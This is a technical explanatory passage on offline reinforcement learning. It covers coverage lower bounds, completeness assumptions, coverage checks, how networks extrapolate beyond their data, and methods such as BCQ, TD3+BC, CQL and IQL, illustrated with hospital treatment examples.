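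With 20 features, their construction has ten ordinary states and one special state at each step, and the data contain only the ordinary ones. The special state's features are a blend of the ordinary states' features, scaled so that linearity makes its value √10 times theirs. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the multiplication repeats at every step and reaches a factor of 10^9 after 18 steps. The only informative data are the rewards at the last step, which are +1 or −1 and have a mean of either zero or one billionth. A policy that starts in the special state is worth 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if it is one billionth. Distinguishing the two means takes about 10^18 draws.

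In this construction the policy visits a state that is missing from the data, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite. The gap doesn't show in the features, which the data cover evenly. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that a small coefficient for every policy is not enough, even when the function class contains the correct value function. In their problem the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the class contains two functions, one of which is correct. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

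The learner in this problem makes one real choice. A safe action has a known value of 3/8 (in suitable units), and a risky one leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states. From there the process moves to a state X with reward 1, or to a state Y with reward 0. Intermediate states outside the group lead to Y or to a third state, Z, but no policy can reach them. The dataset samples all the intermediate states equally and omits Z. There are two possibilities:

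- Half the intermediate states belong to the group, and each leads to X with probability 1/4. The risky action is worth 1/4, so the safe one is better.
- A quarter belong to the group, and each leads to X with probability 1/2. The risky action is worth 1/2, so it is better.

In both cases, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from intermediate states end in X, 3/8 in Z and 1/2 in Y, so the overall frequencies don't distinguish the two. To work out which intermediate states belong to the group, the learner would have to see some of them more than once, and repeats become rare as the number of intermediate states grows. Knowing the value function doesn't help either, because the reward in Z makes all intermediate states equally valuable. The difficulty comes from records of states that no policy can reach, so adding data can make a dataset harder to learn from. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*.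 They prove a similar result for data that come from actual policies, where the required number of samples grows either with S or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective horizon.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantees

A common remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*. Bootstrapping replaces a value function f with a target, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state according to f. Completeness requires the function class to contain this target for every f in the class. Each round is then an ordinary prediction problem whose correct answer is in the class, and errors do not compound as they do in the construction by Wang and colleagues. If the data also cover all policies, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states.

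A bigger network does not reliably provide Bellman completeness. Enlarging the function class can only help realizability, but each added function brings a new Bellman target that the class may not contain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can violate completeness more severely.

Wang and colleagues show that linear values suffice if the policy stays close to the data, but their error bound multiplies together a mismatch factor for every step. Over 18 steps, a factor of 1.1 multiplies to 5.6, and a factor of 2 multiplies to 262,144. Keeping whole treatment histories instead of separate transitions also helps. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that a polynomial number of histories is enough when every policy's values are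 linear and the data cover every policy. This is a reason to keep patient identifiers when preparing a dataset.

Completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct a problem that begins with two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better action leads to state B, where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to state A, where the recorded action gives 0 and there are two untried actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −2. A correct value function assigns 1 to both states, because the best action in each gives 1. But a learner that can't tell which untried action is safe can be sure of getting 1 only in B.

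Until the learner can distinguish the first two actions, it loses about 1/2 on average, however small Δ is. If Δ is 0.01 and there are very many intermediate states, distinguishing them takes on the order of 10,000 samples. In simpler problems, a learner that confuses two actions that differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01.

Liu and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a condition on the decision itself. One option is a clear margin between the best action and the next best in every state. Another is *regularization*, which penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. With regularization, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the previous result. For single decisions, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a rate of 1/ε in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*,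 although the slower 1/ε² returns when the regularization is weak. These rates are partly due to a change in the goal, since the shortfall now includes the regularization term. Regularization doesn't replace pessimism either. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example in which a regularized learner without a pessimism penalty fails despite good coverage of the best policy.

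Another line of work relaxes the coverage requirement. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a Bayesian coefficient that averages over the models still plausible given the data, and proves that it is never larger than the corresponding worst-case coefficient and is sometimes smaller. However, the average depends on the prior, which the data may never correct, as in the lever example.

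The dataset alone cannot establish most of these conditions. Realizability concerns the values of all state-action pairs, including those missing from the data. Completeness has the same problem for every function in the class. Steier (2026) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and suggests a partial test for linear classes. The test is to fit value functions to part of the data and measure, on the rest, how far they are from their own bootstrapping targets. If the mismatch grows with the horizon, the class is wrong. If it doesn't, the class has passed the test only in the region the data cover.

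### Checks to run before training

The simplest check is to count how often each state-treatment pair occurs. Xi, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning*, use a bound in which the error of the estimated transition probabilities shrinks as 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is this count, but they note that exact counting is impossible in large continuous spaces. Splitting each of 20 measurements into "high" and "low" gives about a million states and 26 million state-treatment pairs, most of which will never appear in any hospital's records. Coarser groups give larger counts, but a count of 500 may then include no patients similar to the one in question.

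Density estimates replace counts with a smooth measure of how densely the data cover a region. For a specific policy, one can estimate the ratio d^π/μ directly by training a classifier to distinguish recorded pairs from pairs in the policy's rollouts. With equal numbers of both, if the classifier gives a pair probability 0.99 of coming from the policy, the estimated ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Steier includes density ratios among the quantities to estimate before deployment. The classifier will usually return a finite ratio even where the true one is infinite, and errors in the world model carry over into the rollouts.

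For linear models, the *leverage score* φᵀΛ⁻¹φ measures how poorly the data cover a state-action pair with feature vector φ. The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset, plus the identity matrix. The score is 1 for a feature direction that never appears in the data and 1/100 for one that appears 99 times. Jin and colleagues use its square root, times a constant, as their penalty. But in the construction by Wang and colleagues, the unrecorded special state has the same leverage score as the recorded states, because its features are a combination of theirs. The score is reliable only if the transitions are also linear in the features, as Jin and colleagues assume.

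Nearest-neighbor distance needs no such model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short program that scores a proposed action by its average distance to the closest actions in the dataset, and warns that real systems need a measure that takes the state into account. When only actions are compared, a large dose of the blood-pressure drug has close neighbors in the records if patients in shock often got it, even if no patient with normal blood pressure ever did.

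Including the state means deciding again which patients count as close. A common solution is to measure distance in a network's learned representation. But if kidney function made little difference under the usual treatments, the network may have learned to ignore it. Two patients who would respond very differently to a new drug because of their kidney function will then appear close together.

Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) compared datasets for a factory-scheduling problem. The dataset with the highest local density in a learned representation contained only about half as many distinct state-action pairs as a dataset made from random schedules. A good score on any one check also doesn't determine how well a learner will perform. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*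 (2026) mapped the states in its datasets and found that datasets covering similar areas could still give different results with different offline algorithms, partly because some algorithms are more sensitive to uneven coverage.

Steier recommends setting a coverage threshold in advance and not deploying a policy that fails to meet it. When coverage is poor, it is better to use the data to estimate a range for the policy's value, and to wait for more data before trying to improve on current practice.

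## Identifying what a trained network assumes where it has no data

A coverage check can find the gaps in a dataset, but a network trained on that dataset still returns a prediction for every input in them. Suppose three learners see many points on the curve y = x², all with x between −1 and 1, and fit them equally well. At x = 3 their predictions are far apart:

- A network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, typically continues the slope at the edge of the data. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so the prediction is about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
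- A Gaussian process gives more weight to recorded points that are closer, and falls back on a preset mean when none are close. With a mean of 0 and a length scale of 0.3, the usual correlation between x = 1 and x = 3 is about 2 in 10 billion, so the prediction is about 0.
- A quadratic formula fitted to the points gives 9.

The right answer is 9 if y = x² holds everywhere, but the recorded points would be the same if the curve straightened out after x = 1 or fell back to 0. It is easy to see what each learner assumes in this example, but finding out what a large network assumes takes a proof or an experiment.

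### Straight lines and constants

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. It has finitely many bends, so along any ray leading away from the data the function eventually becomes a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the data end. When they trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For two-layer networks, under the standard idealization of infinite width and tiny training steps, they also proved that the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

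These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input never varied or some inputs had only one sign. Xu and colleagues compare such training data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Hospital records have the same kind of gap if every patient with low blood pressure gets the drug.

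Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of networks trained on images and text tend to drift toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that best prediction is the average outcome in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

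Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers. Kang and colleagues propose that, after training, the matrices respond mostly to the few directions in which the training inputs lie. On their explanation, an unfamiliar input has a smaller component in those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers dominate. The fixed numbers alone produce roughly the constant.

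This drift can make a network's choices more cautious. In one test, a network predicted the reward for assigning each of ten labels to an image and for abstaining. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, so the average reward for each label was 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards moved toward −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

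The caution depends on having bad outcomes in the data. If doctors gave a drug only to patients who were likely to do well on it, and 80% of them recovered, a drift toward the average would mean predicting about 80% for unfamiliar patients too. (Some robot world models do predict success for actions that fail.)

The drift also has exceptions. Images altered to mislead a classifier pushed its predictions away from the constant. One kind of image noise did the same to a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network gave higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues don't yet know when the drift is reliable, and they did not test it on sequences of decisions.

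Later work confirms the straight-line tendency and shows that a small design change removes it. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks on functions of one input, including a quadratic. The plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with at least one *layer normalization* leveled off. This operation rescales a layer's outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a much larger input no longer produces a much larger signal. For infinitely wide networks, Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such operation keeps the average prediction over random starting weights within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets make that average grow without limit. Such training sets are very unlikely when inputs are very high-dimensional, which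 may partly explain why Kang and colleagues saw a drift toward constants even in networks without normalization.

In a test on real data, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On held-out proteins in that size range, the plain network explained 58% of the variation and the normalized ones 59–60%. On larger proteins, the gap widened, with the plain network explaining 31% and the normalized ones 50%.

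Leveling off was the better assumption for proteins, but on a true parabola it does worse than a straight line. Ziomek and colleagues accept that a bounded prediction need not be correct. A patient state with 20 measurements has more inputs than a one-variable problem but fewer than an image, so it is not safe to assume either tendency. However, anyone can plot a network's predictions along a ray leading out of the data, because this requires no recorded outcomes. The plot shows how the network extrapolates, but not whether the extrapolation is correct.

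### A probe for learned structure

Such plots are less useful for a network that predicts sequences, where the important question is which histories the network treats as equivalent. In Othello, for example, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should lead to the same predictions about anything that depends on the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*, which applies to foundation models (networks trained on broad data and then adapted to other tasks).

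The probe starts from a candidate world model, a rule that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board. The experimenter makes up a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state, for example by flipping a coin to label each board 0 or 1. The experimenter then fine-tunes a copy of the network on this dataset and records its predictions for other move sequences. Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

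Because the labels are random, a board missing from the small dataset has no correct label. The probe therefore measures how often sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and how often sequences that lead to different boards get different ones. Both measures are necessary, since a network that returned 0 for everything would score perfectly on the first. For continuous states, the probe compares the network with a control learner that receives the true state. Pairs of inputs that get similar predictions from the control should also get similar predictions from the network.

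### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The main experiment concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

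Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On held-out solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline in which the planet stays where it is, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

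The probe gave very different results. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning on simple functions of this state, the network gave nearly the same output for some orbits with very different states, and quite different outputs for others with nearly identical states.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the force law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A control that averaged the two recorded cases with the most similar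 true states led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Little can be concluded from the individual formulas, because symbolic regression returns some formula even for predictions that follow no law. The control also had an advantage because it received the masses directly, while the network had to infer them from positions. That is almost impossible for a planet's own mass, which barely affects its orbit. But this advantage can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the masses canceled out. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the probe result was again poor.

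The Othello results suggest that such networks learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. In all five architectures tested, the best-ranked move was legal more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the boards were often wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. In the probe, too, the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. They had been trained to predict moves, which hardly requires telling such boards apart.

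High accuracy on held-out orbits doesn't establish that a network has learned the law that governs them. The held-out systems came from the same simulator as the training data, and a predictor based on Kepler's ellipses would also have done well on them. That predictor would be useless for a spacecraft that fires its engine, an action that never appears in the recorded orbits.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave the positions along an orbit and 10 of 450 force values, without identifying the values as forces. Most of the predictions for the other values were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer ones have replaced all three models, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

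A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), attributes the failure to missing inductive biases rather than to transformers themselves. It proposes three general biases: spatial smoothness, stability against accumulating errors, and temporal locality, which means that the next state depends on the recent past. It claims that these are both necessary and sufficient for a transformer to learn a correct world model. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and used a separate symbol for each, so its design did not encode which intervals were close together. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but chose the intervals because they worked better. If the reply is right about smoothness, choosing the design that predicted best may have made the law harder to learn.

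The reply is consistent with the original finding, since in both the result depends on the learner's bias. A more practical limitation is that the probe can only test for a world model that somebody has already specified. The true state is known for orbits and board games, but nobody has a complete list of the variables that make up a sepsis patient's state.

### How a network's bias differs from a universal prior

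When several hypotheses fit the data, a network's predictions depend on its prior, as they do in Solomonoff induction. But a network's prior is implicit and depends on its architecture, training procedure and random initialization. McCormick's pea-plant networks, for example, differed only in randomness but made different predictions for the new cross.

Ziomek and colleagues show that a network's architecture alone does not determine how it extrapolates. Even with layer normalization, some settings of the weights fit the training data as well as possible but give arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. The bound on predictions exists because gradient descent from a random start tends not to reach those settings. Ziomek and colleagues also cite evidence that the choice of optimizer changes how networks extrapolate.

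There is some evidence that networks are biased toward simple functions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues on ReLU networks with random weights and binary inputs and outputs. The probability that such a network computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's compressed description. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, but the description length is measured with one particular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor is biased toward whatever is short in some description language. Saying that networks are biased toward simplicity is therefore informative only if one also specifies the language and explains why it suits the data.

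The parabola shows why the language matters. In most programming languages, "square the input" is a very short program, so a predictor that favors short programs would soon predict a parabola. Beyond the same training points, a plain ReLU network continues in a straight line, which is simple to build from ReLU units.

Sterkenburg also explains why no trained network can match the generality of Solomonoff induction, using an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of bits that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and appends a bit to which the predictor gave at most one half. Every network therefore has assumptions that fail for some computable pattern. Calling the network an approximation of Solomonoff induction doesn't help,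 because any computable predictor would qualify as one on a suitably chosen reference machine.

Researchers can still try to train a network toward the ideal. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a universal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. They prove that with unlimited data this procedure produces a version of Solomonoff's predictor, if the network can represent it and training can find it. In practice, larger networks came closer, but Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that any of them is universal. Their method makes part of the bias explicit, because the experimenter chooses how likely each program is.

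The architecture still affected how networks extrapolated. In a simpler experiment, each bit depended on a varying number of earlier bits, and the best possible predictor was known. After training on 256-bit sequences, a large transformer matched that predictor, and a large LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, came close. On 1,024-bit sequences, the LSTM did best and the transformer failed to generalize. Both had trained on the same kind of data, and their results at 256 bits gave little sign of this difference.

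### When the bias matches the world

A learner whose bias matches the world extrapolates correctly, sometimes very far beyond its data. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU units with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks to predict how objects move under each other's gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. The networks extrapolated badly to new masses and distances. The researchers then added an input for each pair of objects, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. This input can be computed from the original ones, so it added no information. But it left the network only a nearly linear function to learn, and the network extrapolated much better. Lemos and colleagues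 (2023), whom Vafa and colleagues cite, built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered his law of gravity from orbital data.

In each of these cases, someone already knew a good deal about the answer. Broad pretraining is more promising when nobody does, because a network may pick up a suitable bias from other data. For example, after pretraining on game records, the Othello transformer could learn to tell which color had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without pretraining. It scored no better than the network without pretraining on the inductive bias probe, so a network can gain a useful bias without learning the full state. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better on other tasks, and they suggest that text written by people suits human problems better than random programs do.

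Pretraining may also help by filling gaps in the data. If the pretraining data include hospitals that give the clot-dissolving drug after hour 24, and their patients are comparable, a prediction for hour 30 is no longer an extrapolation. If no hospital gave the drug that late, the prediction still relies on a pattern from other drugs or conditions.

We can test whether a bias matches by holding back a whole region of the data instead of a random sample, as in the protein test. For the stroke records, we would train on patients who got the drug before hour 18 and test on those who got it between hours 18 and 24. If a learner does well on several such splits, its predictions just beyond hour 24 deserve some trust, unless something changes there that can't be seen in the earlier data, such as a sudden rise in bleeding.

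Agreement among networks is much weaker evidence. Ten plain ReLU networks initialized with different random weights would probably all predict about 5 for the parabola at x = 3, because they all tend to extrapolate in a straight line.

The most direct evidence is an outcome measured outside the range of the data. At x = 2, the ReLU network predicts about 3, the Gaussian process about 0 and the quadratic 4. A single accurate measurement of 4 would count heavily against the first two and make the quadratic's prediction of 9 at x = 3 more plausible. It would not rule out a curve that follows the parabola up to x = 2 and then levels off.

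## Learning action values from a fixed dataset

A bad extrapolation can make Q-values wrong even for actions that appear thousands of times in the record, because the usual way of learning them uses the network's own predictions for untried actions as training targets. By contrast, a network that predicts recovery rates can be badly wrong about hour 30 and still be right about hour 10.

### How an untried action enters the update

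*Q-learning* goes through the recorded tuples (s, a, r, s′) and moves each estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′.

The record supplies r and s′, but the Q-values at s′ come from the network, and the maximum is taken over every action available there. In the sepsis problem, the doctors gave one of 25 possible treatments. If the network overestimates any of the other 24, the maximum may select it. Underestimates usually do no harm because they don't affect the maximum.

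Bootstrapping can turn a small error in the value of an untried action into a large one. Suppose a single state has two actions, a and b, and γ = 0.99. Both actions give a reward of 0 and lead back to the same state, so both are worth 0, but only a appears in the dataset. If the network always values b at 0.1 more than a, the target for a is 0.99 × (Q(a) + 0.1). Starting from 0, Q(a) moves to 0.099, then to 0.197, and eventually settles at 9.9. The training error is then zero, because the target is also 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, even though the true value of a is 0.

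If the network's value for b is instead 2% higher than its value for a, each update multiplies Q(a) by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. Starting from 1, Q(a) grows without bound, reaching 2.7 after 100 updates and about 17,000 after 1,000.

Whether this happens depends on how the learner generalizes. In a table with a separate entry for each action, Q(b) keeps its initial value, so Q(a) can't grow without bound. In a network, the two actions share weights, so raising Q(a) tends to raise Q(b). Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this a vicious loop and prove that it can make gradient descent diverge to infinity.

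### A learner that does worse than its data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of unseen state-action pairs. They trace it to a mismatch between the pairs in the dataset and those the current policy would visit, and they list three causes. First, the pair may be missing from the dataset. Second, when transitions are random, the dataset may contain too few examples of the pair, so the target averages over an unrepresentative set of next states. Third, the network may fit a rare pair poorly, even if the policy would choose it often, because training weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset.

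They tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an algorithm called DDPG. Hopper's actions are continuous, so no program can check every action to find the maximum. DDPG therefore trains two networks, a *critic* that estimates Q-values and an *actor* that outputs the action the critic values most. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and a new one learned only from the resulting data:

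- The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the new agent learned from everything it had experienced.
- Both agents trained at the same time from the same growing dataset, but only the first chose the actions, with a little noise.
- A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behavior.

The new agent did significantly worse than the first agent in all three settings. When the two trained side by side, the gap appeared in every trial, although they used the same algorithm and data. (Ostrovski and colleagues later found the same gap on Atari games.) The first agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the new agent's were unstable or diverged.

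When trained on the expert data, the new agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Expert data contains few bad outcomes, so the agent has little evidence for lowering the value it assigns to bad actions.

### Restricting the choice to plausible actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. It trains a generative model G on the record to produce actions resembling those taken in a given state. The policy draws n actions from G, lets another network adjust each one by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q-value:

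π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ.

The target uses the same restricted choice. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate. If the critics estimate 4 and 10 and the lower estimate has a weight of 0.75, the combined value is 5.5. Disagreement between the critics therefore lowers an action's estimated value.

The settings n and Φ determine how far the policy can depart from the actions in the dataset. BCQ imitates those actions when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and Φ spans the whole action range.

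Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems with finitely many states, a tabular version of BCQ finds the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the dataset, if the dataset consists of complete trajectories. That policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from any recorded state. In the experiments, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behavior policy on every task. On one task, the dataset was 100,000 steps from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest, and BCQ did much better than this noisy expert.

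BCQ depends on the generative model, which is also a network trained on limited data. If 1% of its proposals are implausible, a set of 10 contains at least one implausible proposal about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. The policy will pick such a proposal whenever the critic overestimates its value. But with few proposals, BCQ may miss a good treatment that doctors used only occasionally.

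### Adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a much simpler change works about as well as the elaborate methods of the time. They started from TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and added an imitation term to the actor's objective. Their method, TD3+BC (the BC stands for behavior cloning), trains the actor to maximize

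λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the recorded pairs (s, a), with λ = α / (average of |Q| over the data). They also rescale the state variables. Dividing by the average |Q| keeps the balance between reward and imitation the same whether the task counts rewards in ones or in thousands.

Suppose an action can range from −1 to 1 and Q-values average 100. With Fujimoto and Gu's default of α = 2.5, a 10% higher Q-value adds 0.25 to the actor's objective, so the actor will move up to 0.5 away from the recorded action for that gain. With α = 20, it would move up to 1.4, most of the way across the range. Fujimoto and Gu saw practically no difference between α = 2 and α = 3, but performance began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4.

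In a much wider test, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ran TD3+BC on nine simulated walking and running tasks and found that it scored far worse when the imitation term was weak. In Fujimoto and Gu's units, where a larger α means weaker imitation, the mean score was 66.6 for values of α up to 3, 41.9 between 3 and 20, and 19.3 between 20 and 80. Too strong an imitation term also lowered the mean score, but only to 62.6 at α = 0.2.

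Choi and colleagues did better with a chain of four actors. The first stays close to the data and supplies the actions for the bootstrapping targets. Each later actor stays close to the one before it, and only the last one controls the robot. In the middle range, the chain scored 79.9 and TD3+BC scored 41.9. The final actor moved further from the recorded actions than TD3+BC's actor, but the actions used in the targets stayed closer to the recorded ones. Keeping every later actor close to the first one instead worked about equally well on average, so the main benefit may come from computing targets with actions close to the data rather than from the chain.

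Another problem with the squared penalty is that averaging it over the data pulls the actor toward the mean of the recorded actions, as Choi and colleagues show. If half the doctors give a low dose to a certain kind of patient and half give a high dose, the penalty pulls the actor toward a middle dose that none of them gave.

### Lowering the values of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the actor alone and changes the critic. In the form that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyze in most detail, the critic minimizes

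α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (Q − target)².

The bracketed term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy prefers and raises the values of actions in the data. A common version replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum, so it mainly lowers the values that are currently highest.

With a separate table entry for each pair, the result of an update is easy to calculate:

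Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1).

If the learned policy takes an action half the time and the doctors took it 5% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 10 and the penalty is 9α. If the policy takes an action 10% of the time and the doctors took it half the time, the action's estimated value rises by 0.8α. CQL can therefore overestimate the value of an action that is common in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove only that, if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the bound holds for every action separately, but it is looser.

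For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears in the data in every recorded state, so it doesn't cover a treatment that a guideline rules out. In the formula, an action with π_β = 0 would get an infinite penalty. In a network, penalizing one action also affects similar ones, so the size of the reduction depends on the network's inductive bias.

The main difficulty in practice is choosing α. The value the theorem requires falls as data accumulate, but it depends on constants that nobody knows for a real ward. If α is too small, the overestimates remain. If it is too large, the values mostly reflect how often doctors chose each treatment, and the policy does little more than copy the doctors.

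### Learning only from recorded actions

Another approach avoids evaluating untried actions during training. The simplest version replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the next recorded action. In the example with actions a and b, the target for a becomes 0.99 × Q(a), and the estimate shrinks to the correct value of 0. The resulting Q-values are estimates for the behavior policy, and a learner can improve on that policy once, after training, by choosing the action with the highest value.

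That last choice still compares recorded actions with untried ones. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever another action's value comes within a set margin of the recorded action's, with more weight on histories that went well. Their method set a new record on a benchmark of Atari data in 2021. But Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) report in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that a single improvement does poorly when the learner has to combine parts of several mediocre histories.

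Their own method, implicit Q-learning or IQL, makes repeated improvements using only recorded actions. It trains a second function V(s) to estimate the value of the best recorded actions in a state by minimizing

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

over the recorded pairs. The indicator 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, so with τ = 0.9 an action better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that is worse. The solution is called an *expectile*. The Q-function then learns from the target r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum over actions.

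Suppose two treatments in a state have values of 0 and 10 and occur equally often. With τ = 0.5, V is their average, 5. With τ = 0.9 it is 9, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 10. If the better treatment makes up only 10% of the data, V is 5 at τ = 0.9 and 9.2 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ therefore gives rare good treatments more weight in V. However, if all the treatments are equally good and their estimates differ only by noise, a high τ gives more weight to the estimates that noise has pushed up, and overestimation returns.

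IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action whose Q-value is 1 point above V(s) gets a weight of about 20, and one whose Q-value is 1 point below gets about 0.05. The policy can therefore favor the best recorded actions, but this method doesn't search for better ones outside the dataset.

IQL still extrapolates from one patient to another. Almost no two patients have exactly the same state, so V can reflect the best of several treatments only because the network pools data from patients it treats as similar. If those patients differ in a way that matters, V for one patient may include the benefit of a drug that helped another.

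### Actions between and beyond the recorded ones

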